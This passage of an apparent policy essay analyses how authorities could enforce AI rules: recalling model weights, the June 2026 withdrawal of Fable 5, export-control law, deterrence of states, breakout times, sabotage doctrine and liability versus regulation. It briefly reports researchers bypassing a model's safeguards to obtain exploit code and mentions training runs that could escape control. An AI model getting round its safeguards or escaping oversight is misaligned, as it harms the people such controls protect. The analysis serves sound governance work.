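Searches help, but a search that finds nothing leaves some doubt. Suppose the authority puts the chance that Marram has hidden a copy at 30 per cent, and a search would find an existing copy 60 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden copy is

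0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7),

or about 15 per cent. A second, independent search of the same quality would bring it down to about 6 per cent. Network logs that show no large outgoing transfer, and employees who have a reason to talk, could reduce it further.

Deletion also destroys evidence of what the model could do, and nobody can reverse it if a court later sides with the developer. The authority could instead hold the weights under seal until the case is over. That preserves the evidence and lets the authority correct a mistake, but it leaves one more copy that could be stolen.

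### The withdrawal of June 2026

American AI companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Customers send questions and receive answers over the internet but never have a copy of the model. A government can therefore have such a model withdrawn even after millions of people have used it, as the US government did in June 2026.

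On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

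On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals, including US residents and its own employees, from using two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the shutdown took only hours and that no government had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

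David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass could turn the model into a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry, though it supports a clear statute giving the government power to block unsafe models.

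The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless requests than before.

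### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it now needs a licence without first making a public rule. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the department cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. But the department applied it to foreigners from every country and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

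Even if the models are controlled technology, answering a foreigner's question may not be an export. Under American law, someone who releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But a person who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and its old exception for cloud services supports the same conclusion.

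The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a very large number of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak, because giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export under export rules, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

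Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible. On this view, a model's answers might count as controlled technology if, for example, they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. That would support a ban on such answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the department's reading, and the government lifted the controls a week later. If the Senate passes the Remote Access Security Act, it would give future orders a firmer basis.

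The government has since drawn up a framework for new models but had not published it by October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Developers therefore can't easily tell what would trigger another withdrawal.

### What the withdrawal reached

The weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled, so the company could cut off every user in the world at once, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

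The withdrawal did not affect anything users had obtained between 9 and 12 June. A list of software flaws remained just as useful to an attacker until someone fixed them, and a rival could still use saved answers for distillation. Three days limit how much anyone can collect, but if a model has been available for a year, others may already have copied much of what it can do.

The withdrawal also did not remove similar abilities from the market. Anthropic tested several other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

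The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly recall a hosted model from a company that obeys. But if Marram ignored the letter, the authority would have to seize Marram's servers or go to its cloud provider, and Marram could use the delay to move the weights.

A developer may also give the weights themselves to a few partners. Recalling the model then depends on all of them. If ten partners each have an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the file within a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

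### After theft or publication

A company can't cancel stolen model weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. The thief's copy works as well as the original, and because the original is still there, the company may not notice the theft for some time.

Theft can still be easier to contain than publication. A thief who wants an advantage over rivals has a reason to keep the file secret, so only a few copies may exist. If investigators learn within hours which server received the file, they may be able to seize it before the file is copied elsewhere. After a few weeks, they would face the same problem as with Marram's deletion, except that they might not know whose premises to search.

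*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards by training the model a little further, and they routinely do. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models without their safeguards.

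An order could still require Marram to take down its download page and large sites to remove copies. That would keep some casual users from getting the model, but it would do little to stop anyone who had already downloaded it from using it. Dissolving Marram would have no effect, because the model no longer depends on the company.

The law is also less helpful at this stage. American export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

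### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists have studied decisions of this kind since the 1970s. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Development can't be undone, so waiting keeps both options open. If people will learn more in the meantime, waiting has extra value because they can use what they learn, and this is true even if they don't mind risk.

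Publishing a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose a developer has finished a model and could spend six months testing it before release. Waiting would cost $5 billion in lost benefits. There is a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause $500 billion in losses. The tests would certainly reveal any danger.

If nobody can recall the model, releasing it now has an expected loss of 2 per cent of $500 billion, or $10 billion, while waiting costs $5 billion. If a recall would work 60 per cent of the time and prevent the whole loss when it does, the expected loss from releasing now falls to 40 per cent of $10 billion, or $4 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting.

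More generally, let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, L the loss, r the chance that a recall works and C the cost of waiting. Waiting is better if

p × (1 − r) × L > C.

| Chance that recall works | Expected loss from releasing now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| 30% | $7 billion | $5 billion | Wait |
| 50% | $5 billion | $5 billion | Equal |
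| 60% | $4 billion | $5 billion | Release |
| 90% | $1 billion | $5 billion | Release |

Offering a model through a hosted service can therefore be justified even when publishing its weights is not. *Policy Approaches*, from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, describes staged release, in which developers widen access step by step as they evaluate the risks. Suppose that hosting the model for six months, instead of publishing it at once, gives up $1 billion in benefits and makes recall 90 per cent reliable. The expected cost is then $1 billion plus 10 per cent of $10 billion, or $2 billion, which is lower than the expected cost of either waiting or publishing immediately.

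A recall counts as successful only if the authority notices the danger and switches the model off before the damage happens. If one user could cause the entire $500 billion loss on the first afternoon, r is close to zero even for a hosted model.

Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how many dangerous models the tests would catch. If they would catch only 40 per cent, waiting would avoid $4 billion of the $10 billion expected loss. It would then not be worth its $5 billion cost, even for a model that nobody can recall.

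### What waiting costs

Delay can also do irreversible damage. If a model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month, a six-month delay results in 6,000 preventable deaths. The EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that security teams couldn't use the best models to find and fix software flaws during the June withdrawal. An attacker who broke in through an unfixed flaw that month may have done permanent harm.

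Such losses fit into Arrow and Fisher's argument as part of the cost of waiting. If that cost rises from $5 billion to $12 billion, the developer should release the model even if nobody can recall it. Someone therefore has to estimate the losses from both releasing and waiting, because irreversibility alone doesn't settle the decision.

Waiting also prevents less harm if other developers don't wait. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival will publish an equally dangerous model during the six months, waiting prevents only 30 per cent of the expected loss, or $3 billion. A rule that binds every developer avoids this problem only where the authority can enforce it.

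### Cutting off large-scale use

Another reply to the case for waiting is that a copied model still needs chips to run, and needs more of them as more people use it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Large cloud providers are a likely chokepoint.

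According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year to serve around a billion people. That is about one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users. At that ratio, Marram's own 2,000 chips could serve about 2.3 million people. An authority that cut Marram off from every cloud provider would prevent its model from becoming a global product, but Marram could still reach a sizeable group of customers.

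This works well if the danger grows with the number of users, as with a model that gives bad medical advice, but poorly if a few users can do most of the harm. The people who attacked the hospital with Marram's model needed only one copy, which a single server could run.

What can be undone also depends on how the technology changes. Some models perform best when they use a lot of compute on each request. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that developers can run fewer copies of these models at the same time. A thief with one server would also get less out of such a model than its developer does.

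But the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI finds that it has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $110,000 in a year. Much of the saving comes from newer models, so someone who has only an old model saves less, unless they distil it into a smaller one. Even so, a cut-off that leaves Marram with 2,000 chips would restrain it less each year.

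## When the violator is a state

Every penalty described so far needs a government that is stronger than the violator and willing to act. Marram's government can fine the company, jail its directors or send police to the data centre. If the government itself ordered the forbidden training run, no higher authority can impose these penalties. A foreign court could award $100 billion in damages against the government, but it could not force the government to pay.

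As with a company, deterring a state requires an expected sanction larger than the gain, and a state's gain may be much larger. A government may expect lasting military superiority from superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work). Suppose it values the model at $2 trillion, and an embargo would cost it $200 billion a year. If it expects other countries to keep up the embargo for three years, its expected loss is $600 billion, so the embargo won't deter it even if it is certain to be imposed.

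Other countries may also prefer not to punish. Suppose joining an embargo would cost each of ten countries $20 billion. Each country that joins makes future violations less likely, which is worth $5 billion to each of the ten. If all ten join, each pays $20 billion and gains $50 billion. But a country that stays out saves $20 billion and gives up only $5 billion, so each has a reason to leave the embargo to the others.

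### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating. He put the point as a question in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961: "After detection—what?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) compares his answers with what happened over the next forty years.

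Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures return to the situation before the treaty, for example by resuming nuclear tests after the other side has done so. They deter poorly because the cheater may win and can hardly lose, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures, such as a large military build-up, leave the cheater worse off in the long run. But the injured countries have to pay for the build-up and risk an arms race, so the threat works only if they are clearly prepared to do both.

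With AI, a restorative response would be for other countries to start forbidden training runs of their own. That might preserve the balance of power, but it would multiply the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

Iklé doubted that injured countries would punish a violator for long, because they might care more about other policies. Roberts adds that a violation may threaten only some members of a treaty. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. A government that doesn't want to act can also dispute the evidence. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, many friendly governments concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. A satellite image of a data centre would be at least as easy to dispute.

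Sanctions have sometimes helped. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said they played an important part in North Korea's nuclear concessions of the 1990s. But North Korea later left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the UN sanctions that followed did not end its programme.

### Denial and punishment

A government can also deter a violation by making it unlikely to succeed. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) called this deterrence by denial and contrasted it with deterrence by punishment. According to Schaub (2009), a denial threat reduces what the target gains from defiance, while a punishment threat increases what it loses.

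Let G be the value of the forbidden model to the government, s the project's chance of success, C its cost and p × F the expected punishment. The government goes ahead if

s × G > C + p × F.

Suppose the model is worth $2 trillion and the project costs $150 billion. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the expected punishment would have to exceed $1.65 trillion to deter the government. If chip controls and inspections reduce the chance of success to 10 per cent, an expected punishment of just over $50 billion is enough. Below 7.5 per cent, the project isn't worth its cost even without the threat of punishment.

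Denial can take place before a violation, as with export controls, or after it, as with a cyberattack on a running cluster. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a paper on denial strategies, cites Snyder's earlier work to argue that the means of denial remain useful when deterrence fails. For example, inspectors who can cut a data centre's power can stop a training run even if the threat of doing so deterred nobody. By contrast, if the threat of an embargo fails, the model already exists by the time other countries impose the embargo, which also harms their own economies.

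### Breakout time and timely detection

Denial has to come before the model is finished. In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a government would need to produce enough material for a bomb after deciding to break the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a related idea called timely detection, which means that inspectors should discover missing material before a government can turn it into a weapon.

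The IAEA checks more dangerous material more often. Its standard goals are to detect a diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. But the agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, well within the one month allowed for detection.

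If B is the breakout time and R is the time from discovering a violation to stopping it, the gap between inspections has to be shorter than

B − R,

since a government may start the day after inspectors leave. Other countries can also lengthen B. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran cut its centrifuges and uranium stockpile, which by American estimates extended its breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

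A draft treaty on AI provides some of the numbers for a similar calculation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's council ordered an inspection, the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

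The timeline below is for a secret run and uses assumed times where the draft sets no deadline.

| Step | Days needed | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: an intelligence agency notices suspicious activity | 10 (assumed) | 10 |
| Attribution: the accused government explains itself | 5 (draft treaty) | 15 |
| Attribution: the council agrees to an inspection | 2 (assumed) | 17 |
| Attribution: inspectors get access | 1 (draft treaty) | 18 |
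| Attribution: inspectors establish what the chips are doing | 3 (assumed) | 21 |
| Decision: the council chooses a response | 4 (assumed) | 25 |
| Response: someone stops the chips | 1 (assumed) | 26 |

At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, training would take:

| H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
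| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The response on day 26 would stop a 29-day run three days before it finished, but by then the government would have saved weights from 90 per cent of the way through training. It would be far too late for a three-day run. In this timeline R is 16 days, so inspectors relying on regular visits to catch a 29-day run would need to come more than once every 13 days. No schedule of visits would work for the three-day run, because the response alone takes longer than the training.

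Hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, so the fastest training runs are mainly a danger at known data centres, where a government might expel the inspectors and start training openly. Other countries would know at once, so most of the first 21 days of the timeline would disappear. They would still have to decide and act within days, which is realistic only if they have agreed on the response in advance.

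The comparison with nuclear material is imperfect because inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing power a catastrophically dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues set their limit low for this reason, so a government that passes it in seven hours has broken the treaty but probably hasn't built superintelligence. The true breakout time could be much longer than seven hours, but it is likely to shrink. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a breakout time of 29 days would become about ten days after one year and three days after two, even if nobody bought another chip. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient.

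### Three proposed responses

Much of the technical work on AI treaties stops at detecting violations. Koopmanschap and Barten say their July 2026 taxonomy of verification methods does not specify what response should follow a violation or what would make that response a deterrent. Three other proposals at least partly answer these questions.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on denial. Within 120 days, members would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites under continuous monitoring. The treaty's council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no member accumulates enough for a quick breakout. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty, which gives those countries a reason to join.

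If a member breaks the rules, the council can require it to give up hardware and can call for sanctions. The draft also allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These are a last resort, and a government that uses them must announce what would make it stop.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the "pause button" proposal, suggests an initial limit of 10^25 operations. It compares prevention to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers are paid. Licences, production quotas and limits built into chips would similarly act before a violation. Seizing illicit chips and fining data centres would come afterwards, like collecting back taxes. These penalties suit a government that wants to control its own companies, but they are little use against a government that ordered the prohibited run, because it would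 have to fine its own data centre or let foreigners in to take the chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on the threat of sabotage. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends the plan, stresses that the sabotage is pre-emption, not retaliation. Rivals would start with mild interference and escalate if the project continued. The main trigger would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human researchers.

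| Proposal | What it prevents | What it punishes | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Runs above 10^24 operations; large clusters outside monitored sites | Treaty violations, through sanctions and loss of chips | A US-China council, or a single member in the last resort |
| Pause button (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | Runs above a limit such as 10^25 operations | Illicit chips and violations by data centres, through seizure and fines | Regulators |
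| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence | Nothing beyond the loss of the project | Rival states |

Against the United States or China, the draft treaty would work much like MAIM. Both are first members of the council, which acts only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against itself. But any member with credible evidence could take Protective Actions alone, and the council would review them afterwards. Stopping one superpower would therefore be up to the other. The treaty would still improve on MAIM alone, because the two countries would have agreed on a limit and would know where most of the chips were.

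### Whether the threat of sabotage deters

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try to continue. This is similar to Iklé's argument about restorative measures, since sabotage takes away the cheater's gain but adds no further penalty.

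Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying is expensive, because a state that expects sabotage must spend heavily to protect its project. In the earlier example, a government that tries and fails loses $150 billion. That loss deters it if sabotage works 95 per cent of the time, when the chance of gaining $2 trillion is worth $100 billion, but not if sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, when that chance is worth $200 billion. The objection is therefore right about moderately reliable sabotage, which would need some punishment as well to deter a state.

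MAIM's reliability depends on conditions that may not last. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI projects use huge data centres, buy chips through fragile supply chains and have poor security. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that MAIM requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. A state that improves its security against terrorists also weakens the deterrent.

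David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that AI systems improving themselves might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months to years. They say that if Abecassis is right, governments could agree on an earlier trigger for sabotage. That would give them more time, but it would also mean threatening sabotage over less dangerous work.

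### False alarms and escalation

An attack on a data centre could start a war, and the evidence behind it could be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival has a secret project. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80 per cent of the years when it has one and in 10 per cent of the years when it doesn't. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1),

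or about 30 per cent. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack an innocent country. An inspection would help a great deal. If inspectors confirm 90 per cent of real projects and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of imagined ones, a confirmed alarm is correct about 88 per cent of the time. But explanation, access and inspection take 11 of the 16 response days in the timeline above, so a government that fears a very short run will be tempted to skip them.

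Governments have acted on disputed evidence before. The United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, and Roberts notes that it failed to persuade critics that the plant had been involved in weapons work. AI projects may be even harder to judge from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires more reliable observation of rivals' progress than its proponents admit.

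Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence. They argue that a government that feared domination would consider sabotage or war with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings, inspections and gradual escalation make a miscalculation less likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

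This reply is convincing if governments already think this way, but some of MAIM's critics doubt that governments have so much foresight. If they are right, preparing openly for sabotage could cause a confrontation that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under an agreed halt. They prefer the halt, and Scher also helped write the draft treaty. Because that treaty relies on military strikes as a last resort, the low rating assumes that members mostly comply.

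Sabotage doesn't always lead to open war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It did not end the nuclear programme, and in June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Unlike China and the United States, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its case is weak evidence of how either country would respond to an attack on its largest data centres.

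### A party that leaves with its chips

Treaties usually let members leave. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. If the country later works towards superintelligence, the remaining members may still take Protective Actions against it.

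A government that wants to leave the agreement to train a forbidden model has little reason to follow this procedure. It could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, and 100,000 H100s could then perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. Moving chips into a few declared sites makes them easier to watch and disable, but it also leaves the government with large clusters ready to use.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently. New chips could require regular approval from several governments. But a country that left just after renewing a 30-day licence could finish the 29-day run. Weekly licences would limit it to about a quarter of the operations, unless its engineers defeated the locks.

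Members could also keep important clusters in third countries as a kind of deposit, which the host could confiscate if the owner left the treaty. But the host would have to be willing to confiscate a superpower's property.

Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would be the surest way to lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided against it because the world would also lose the benefits of running today's AI models. Instead, the draft restricts chip-making equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but every transfer of the equipment would need the council's consent, because chips last a few years while a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

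### Punishers who depend on the violator

The draft treaty relies on American and Chinese influence to bring other countries in, but that influence would also make either country hard to punish. If the United States broke the treaty, a country that imposed sanctions might lose access to Nvidia's chips and American cloud services. Sanctions are most credible against small countries, which probably depend on the treaty's leading members for chips but are also the least able to build superintelligence.

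Sabotage avoids part of this problem because it needs only one capable and willing government. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can deter even if nobody learns who did it, so a country that depends on its rival's trade might dare to act in secret. But very few countries could disable a well-protected American or Chinese project, and the most likely candidates are China against an American project and the United States against a Chinese one.

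Chip licences could also make it easier for a government to act, because it would only have to withhold a signature. If five governments must all sign each renewal, a single refusal blocks it, even if the other four depend on the violator and sign. But the violator will put pressure on the fifth. If only three of the five must sign, a violator that is itself one of the five needs only two dependent partners to keep its chips running.

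## Which risks call for prevention

Prevention delays honest developers along with dishonest ones, while punishment may come only after a dangerous model has spread. Authorities therefore must decide which rules are worth enforcing in advance. In the 1980s, economists studied this choice for hazards such as hotel fires and toxic waste, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

### Four factors

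*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares regulation and liability as ways to control a danger. Under regulation, the state tells people beforehand what precautions to take. Under liability, people choose their own precautions and must pay for any harm they cause. The choice between the two depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

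A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives everyday examples. Someone who chops down a tree in their own garden knows better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, so liability works well. Officials are at little disadvantage when the danger is obvious, as with fast driving near a school. They may even know more when assessing the danger takes medical or ecological expertise.

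If a dam collapses, the damage can exceed everything its owner has, which makes the owner judgment-proof. Some victims can't tell whom to sue. A person with lung cancer may not know whether it came from their workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Other harms are so widely spread that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. In all these cases liability gives people too little reason to be careful, so regulation has the advantage.

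Liability costs less to run than regulation, because a regulator has to check on people whether or not they would ever cause an accident, while courts get involved only after one. If the threat of lawsuits made everyone careful enough to prevent all accidents, there would be no lawsuits to pay for.

A fine for breaking a safety rule counts as regulation in this comparison, because the state still has to decide beforehand what to require.

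### Why the two work better together

In Shavell's model, a company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm h. Society wants to keep the total cost, x + p(x) × h, as low as possible. The company has assets y and faces a lawsuit with probability q if it causes harm, so it minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. It takes only as much care as if the harm were q × min(h, y). Suppose an AI model could cause a loss of $1 trillion, its developer is worth $50 billion, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a lawsuit. The developer then takes precautions suited to a loss of $25 billion, a fortieth of the true figure.

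Regulation fails for a different reason. Shavell assumes that the regulator knows the range of possible harms but not how much harm each company could cause, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Companies that pose little danger then spend too much on precautions, and the most dangerous ones spend too little. A compute threshold has the same fault, because it applies the same rules to a harmless model as to one that excels at hacking if both took the same number of operations to train.

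In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. If the regulator uses only a standard, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on precautions. The table shows what changes when companies are also liable for harm.

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if the state uses only one | Best standard if it uses both |
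|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first row, fear of lawsuits makes most companies spend more than $70 anyway. The standard affects only those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. In the last row, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any company spend more than the standard requires.

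The standard sets a minimum for companies that don't fear lawsuits enough. Liability gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum when they know their work is unusually dangerous, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability. But the last row applies to a catastrophe that would cost far more than any developer owns, and preventing one depends almost entirely on the standard.

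Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies don't. Suppose the companies expect a hazard to add $10,000 to the harm, but the regulator knows it will add $20,000. With the assets and lawsuit risk in the first row, the best standard rises from $70 to $81. If the regulator knows the hazard will add nothing, the companies are already too careful and no standard is needed. Similarly, an agency with secret evidence that models can help attack power grids would have reason to demand more precautions than developers think necessary.

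Even companies that can pay and are sure to be sued may take too little care, according to *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987). The paper studies negligence, a form of liability under which a company pays only if a court finds that it took less care than it should have. The company has to guess how much care the court will expect.

Suppose a developer can spend either $10 million or $20 million on containing the AI systems it tests. The expected harm is $40 million with the smaller budget and $20 million with the larger one. The larger budget is better for society because it prevents $20 million of harm for an extra $10 million. But no court has ruled on such a case, so the developer can only estimate its chance of losing, which it puts at 40 per cent with the smaller budget and 35 per cent with the larger one. It expects to pay 10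 + 0.4 × 40 = $26 million with the smaller budget and 20 + 0.35 × 20 = $27 million with the larger one, so it chooses the smaller.

When companies know almost exactly what courts expect, they tend to spend too much on care, because a little extra makes them nearly certain to win. A compulsory minimum would then make matters worse, since in this model it always increases spending. Kolstad and colleagues cite genetic engineering as a field where uncertainty is great and car accidents as one where it is small. AI testing is currently closer to genetic engineering, so a minimum standard should help. Like Shavell, they would set the minimum below the ideal level of care and rely on liability for the rest. They would consider regulation alone if a lawsuit had no chance of success, as might happen with a new harm whose consequences are unclear but possibly catastrophic.

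### Keeping compute controls for the largest harms

Sastry and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Brian Galle, acknowledge that policymakers have often preferred to tax or penalise harm after it occurs. They accept this as the normal approach and recommend compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. Their main example is harm too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards, as is often the case with catastrophes and threats to national security.

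That principle depends on the violator's ability to pay. For AI, the speed and irreversibility of the harm also matter. An authority can wait for evidence if the harm develops slowly and is reversible, but after an irreversible mistake it can no longer choose differently. The table applies all these considerations to five cases.

| Case | Who knows the risk? | Could the violator pay? | Would it face a penalty? | Cost of checking in advance | Speed and reversibility | Best route |
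|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing paperwork | The developer | Usually | Yes, the gap is visible | High for the harm avoided | Slow; the developer can file late | Fine |
| Diversion of a few chips | The trader | Often not | Uncertain | High, because there are many small sales | Slow; a few chips can do little | Penalties, including prison, and random checks |
| Unlicensed run above a threshold | The developer, in part | Only for modest harm | Likely at a known site, but perhaps too late | Low, because there are few such runs | Months to train, minutes to copy | Prevention, backed by penalties |
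| Small specialised biological model | Specialists | Not for an epidemic | Unlikely, because tracing is hard | Very high if every small run needs a check | Weeks to train; nobody can recall it once published | Prevention, but mostly not through compute |
| Run that could escape control | Nobody, reliably | No | Perhaps not, if nobody could still enforce it | Low next to the possible harm | Possibly days; perhaps irreversible | Prevention before and during the run |

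A developer that publishes its safety framework two months late has probably hurt nobody, so a fine should be enough. Switching off its chips until it complies would be disproportionate, because a single idle day for a cluster of 20,000 H100s would cost $960,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, nearly as much as California's maximum fine. The penalty should be much higher for failing to announce a very large run, because the authority may lose its only chance to stop it.

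Fifty smuggled H100s would need almost 160 years to perform 10^26 operations, which leaves plenty of time to find and punish the trader. But 400 shipments of that size would supply a cluster of 20,000 chips. The authority can tolerate a few small smuggled shipments but has to know whether they are adding up to a large cluster, which is a good reason for random checks.

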